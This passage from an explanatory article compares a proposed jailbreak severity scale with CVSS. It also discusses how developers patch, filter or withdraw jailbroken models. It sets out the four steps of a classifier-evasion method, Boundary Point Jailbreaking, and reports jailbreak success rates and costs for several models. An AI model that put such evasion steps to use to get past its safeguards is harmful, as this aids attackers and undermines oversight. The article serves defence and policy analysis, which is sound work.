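| Capability gain | Damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability | CVSS rates the harm to the attacked system, CJS the help to the attacker |
| Breadth | None | The CVSS rating for spreading damage covers other components, not other uses of the technique |
| Ease of weaponization | Special conditions for the attack | CVSS has two grades and leaves out the attacker's skill with language models |
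| Discoverability | None in the basic score | An optional CVSS rating covers whether attack code is available |

The answers to the other CVSS questions about the attack would differ little from one jailbreak of a hosted model to another, since the attacker is usually a user typing prompts.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025) tested this by rating threats to language models with CVSS 3.1 and with a method from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Six threats were rated critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. The methods use different criteria, such as what the attacker stands to gain in OWASP's and whether a victim must act in CVSS. Under each method, most jailbreaks received the same ratings for impact and for ease or likelihood of attack, so the ratings did little to distinguish between them. This is a good argument for a separate scale, but it does not show that different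 assessors would get consistent results with CJS.

Unlike CVSS, CJS also partly accounts for how often a jailbreak works. A jailbreak scores lower for ease of weaponization if it needs retries, and lower for capability gain if its output is unreliable. But retries matter less to an attacker with a script, who can send the same prompt a thousand times with little effort. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores reproducibility separately from severity. Experts rate each vulnerability from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, which reflects how consistently the vulnerability appears in repeated trials.

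### Log4Shell on both scales

Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021. An attacker could run code on a server by getting a program to log specially crafted text, for instance by typing it into a search box. Oracle describes the vulnerability as easy to exploit over a network without an account. Its damage is high on all three CVSS impact measures and extends beyond Log4j, which gives it the maximum score of 10, according to Rapid7.

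Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell in Log4j's code. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so an assessor scoring the jailbreak today would give it 0 on the first measure, capability gain. That score alone would make the result CJS-0.

Suppose instead that the same thing had happened in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The capability gain would have been high, and the assessor would have gone on to the other measures. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would still have scored 0 for breadth, but the assessor could then have raised the final level because the model had revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software. The two assessments differ only because other tools can now find the flaw.

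Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10, and a server with an old copy of Log4j is as exposed as it was in 2021. CVSS rates the vulnerability, whereas CJS rates how much a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's chance of finding it. A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared the model with.

The baseline has changed since Anthropic published the draft. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated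 GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

If an assessor counts GLM-5.3 among the tools that attackers already have, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Claude should score lower than it would have in June, even though attackers as a whole have become more capable. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but falling CJS levels don't show that AI systems are getting safer.

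### Criticism and adoption

CNAS proposed its own four measures a few days before Anthropic published its draft. Three overlap with Anthropic's: universality, unlocks (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion (how many people can get the technique). The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself. CJS has no separate measure for this, though an AI agent that keeps working on an attack for hours is far more useful to an attacker than a single answer. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency, rather than the developer, reproduce and assess each jailbreak.

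Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers CJS a reasonable start but warns against repeating the history of CVSS. Many organisations used CVSS scores alone to decide what to patch, although the scores measure neither whether attackers are using a vulnerability nor whether the affected machine matters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS with a decision procedure called SSVC for setting federal agencies' patching deadlines. Jailbreak scores raise the same problem, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. Developers cannot know how every customer uses a model, so customers would have to add this information themselves, and the post predicts that most will not.

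The author would prefer an independent body to run the scale and suggests OWASP, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8. The author is a founding member of that project, along with people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support CJS but share the concern about self-assessment, pointing out that developers have a reason to give jailbreaks of their own models low grades. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level does not prevent this, because a developer can give a low score for capability gain in the first place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

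*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the CJS measures. It is unclear whether the forum adapted them from Anthropic's draft. Neither scale seems to have become an established standard by early December 2026.

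Anthropic has committed to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak at the top level of its severity scale, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The programme offers no payment, but anyone can report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected suppliers, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard it as much more open than Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological weapons, and suspect that government pressure explains the difference.

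### Comparing the new classifier with a patch

The classifier that Anthropic added in June looks for the behaviour described in Amazon's report. If it flags a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic reports that this blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases.

Apache's fix for Log4Shell, released in Log4j 2.15.0, changed the code that handled the malicious text. Anthropic's classifier leaves the model's abilities intact. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* explains that the company changed the layer around the model but did not fundamentally change the model itself. Glasswing partners still use the same model, under the name Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

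Opus 4.8 was also one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Somebody who repeats Amazon's request may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block it. This fits Anthropic's aim of withholding only help that other models cannot give. But it suggests that the repair did more to restore Fable 5's intended limits than to keep these findings from attackers.

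A tester can confirm a software patch by repeating the old attack or reading the changed code, but a classifier's success rate depends on which attempts the tester includes. Anthropic did not say how many attempts or wordings its figure covers. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI verified the figure, but Anthropic wrote only that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

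The remaining cases may also matter less than the percentage suggests. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If 1% of attempts produced something useful, and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. But a classifier tends to give the same text the same result each time, so repeating a prompt would probably give a lower chance of success than this, while rewording it might give a higher one.

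Apache's first patch for its web server left it open to a variant of the attack, but the programmers could look for other variants by examining a short piece of code. Nobody can list all the ways to ask a model for help with a vulnerability. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. The proof does not establish how much effort it would take to find one that gets through.

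Finding one has become easier. A safeguard normally either blocks a prompt or lets it through, so an attacker whose prompts all fail learns nothing about how close they came. In February 2026 UK AISI developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which gets round this. CNAS describes the steps:

1. The attacker takes a batch of harmful prompts that the system blocks, and distorts the text at random until some versions get through.
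2. The share that gets through serves as a score, and the attacker adjusts an added piece of text to raise it.
3. The attacker gradually reduces the distortion while keeping the score high.
4. In the end, the added text gets the undistorted prompts through, and often other prompts too.

The method needs only the system's replies, so an attacker could run it again after each new classifier. But it requires many attempts, so a supplier that monitors accounts has some chance of noticing. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

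Since a determined attacker can probably jailbreak a model eventually, the cost of a jailbreak is a better measure than whether one is possible. FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation led by Adam Gleave, estimated this cost for four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (late July 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This is better evidence for Fable 5's safeguards than Anthropic's own figure, because outsiders ran the test and did not limit it to Amazon's technique. However, it covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

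A good patch stops an attack without affecting ordinary use. Apache's web server, for example, could refuse requests for forbidden files without refusing any that visitors were entitled to. A classifier has to separate requests that may look almost identical, since a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it can both ask the model to look for it. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. The new classifier blocks more of them during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure. Resilient Cyber reports that its writer was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when a classifier stopped the request and switched to Opus 4.8.

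A hosted model has an advantage over ordinary software because its users don't have to install a fix. Anthropic could put its classifier in front of Fable 5 before any user regained access to the model. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) points out that Log4Shell remains a threat until every vulnerable copy of Log4j has been protected. Many owners may not know that they have one. A developer of an open-weight model has a similar problem, because it can't add a classifier to copies that people have already downloaded.

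### Can a few examples block a whole class of jailbreaks?

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its vulnerability disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks users to report bad answers through buttons in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, the thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgement, and the form for legal complaints came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreaking method rather than a single reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, arguing that some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

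Alwin Peng and colleagues tested this idea in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one example of each jailbreaking strategy, had a language model write many similar ones, and trained a classifier on the results. The best version of this defence cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the kinds of jailbreak it had seen, and by a factor of more than 15 for a set that differed from them. If attacks had worked 60% of the time, for example, their success rate would drop below 0.25% for the familiar kinds and below 4% for the others.

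These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on the narrower point that a developer does not need years to make a reported jailbreak much less useful. Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. But the protection was much weaker against unfamiliar jailbreaks, which attackers looking for new strategies will try to produce. Google is therefore probably right that a general solution will take long-term work. Reports are still useful in the meantime, because a developer can't train a classifier on an example that nobody has sent.

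### Training, service changes and withdrawal

Filters such as Anthropic's classifier are the quickest repair because they don't change the main model. Developers can also train the model to refuse. This changes its parameters, so the refusals remain even when no filter is running. But the developer has to retest the model for side effects, and the training may not carry over to the next model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Unskilled attackers got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field tested. DeepSeek could have checked for this by rerunning the old prompts before release.

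A supplier can also change the service without changing the model or its filters. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and detect repeated attempts. Another approach, used for Mythos 5, is to decide who may use a capability instead of inferring each user's purpose from the prompt. Security professionals could then get the help with penetration testing that Fable 5 now refuses them. This requires the supplier to know who its users are. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone.

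Withdrawing a hosted model stops every jailbreak of it, including undiscovered ones, but also stops every legitimate use. By Anthropic's count, the order affected hundreds of millions of people, which was far out of proportion to a jailbreak that gave attackers no more help than Haiku 4.5 could. Withdrawal for a few days might be reasonable if a universal jailbreak were helping attackers shut down a power grid, a case Anthropic gives as an example of the highest severity.

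None of these measures works reliably on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Zhipu AI could put a filter in front of GLM-5.3 on its own servers, but someone running a private copy can leave it out. The effects of refusal training remain in the downloaded parameters, but users can weaken them with further training. An order like the one of 12 June could stop the company from distributing more copies, but it would not delete existing ones. The developer therefore has its best chance to prevent misuse before release.

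After release, the remaining option is to protect the systems that attackers might target. Anthropic had given Glasswing partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, partly for this reason. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models like GLM-5.3 became available. Programmers can patch these vulnerabilities because they are flaws in ordinary code.
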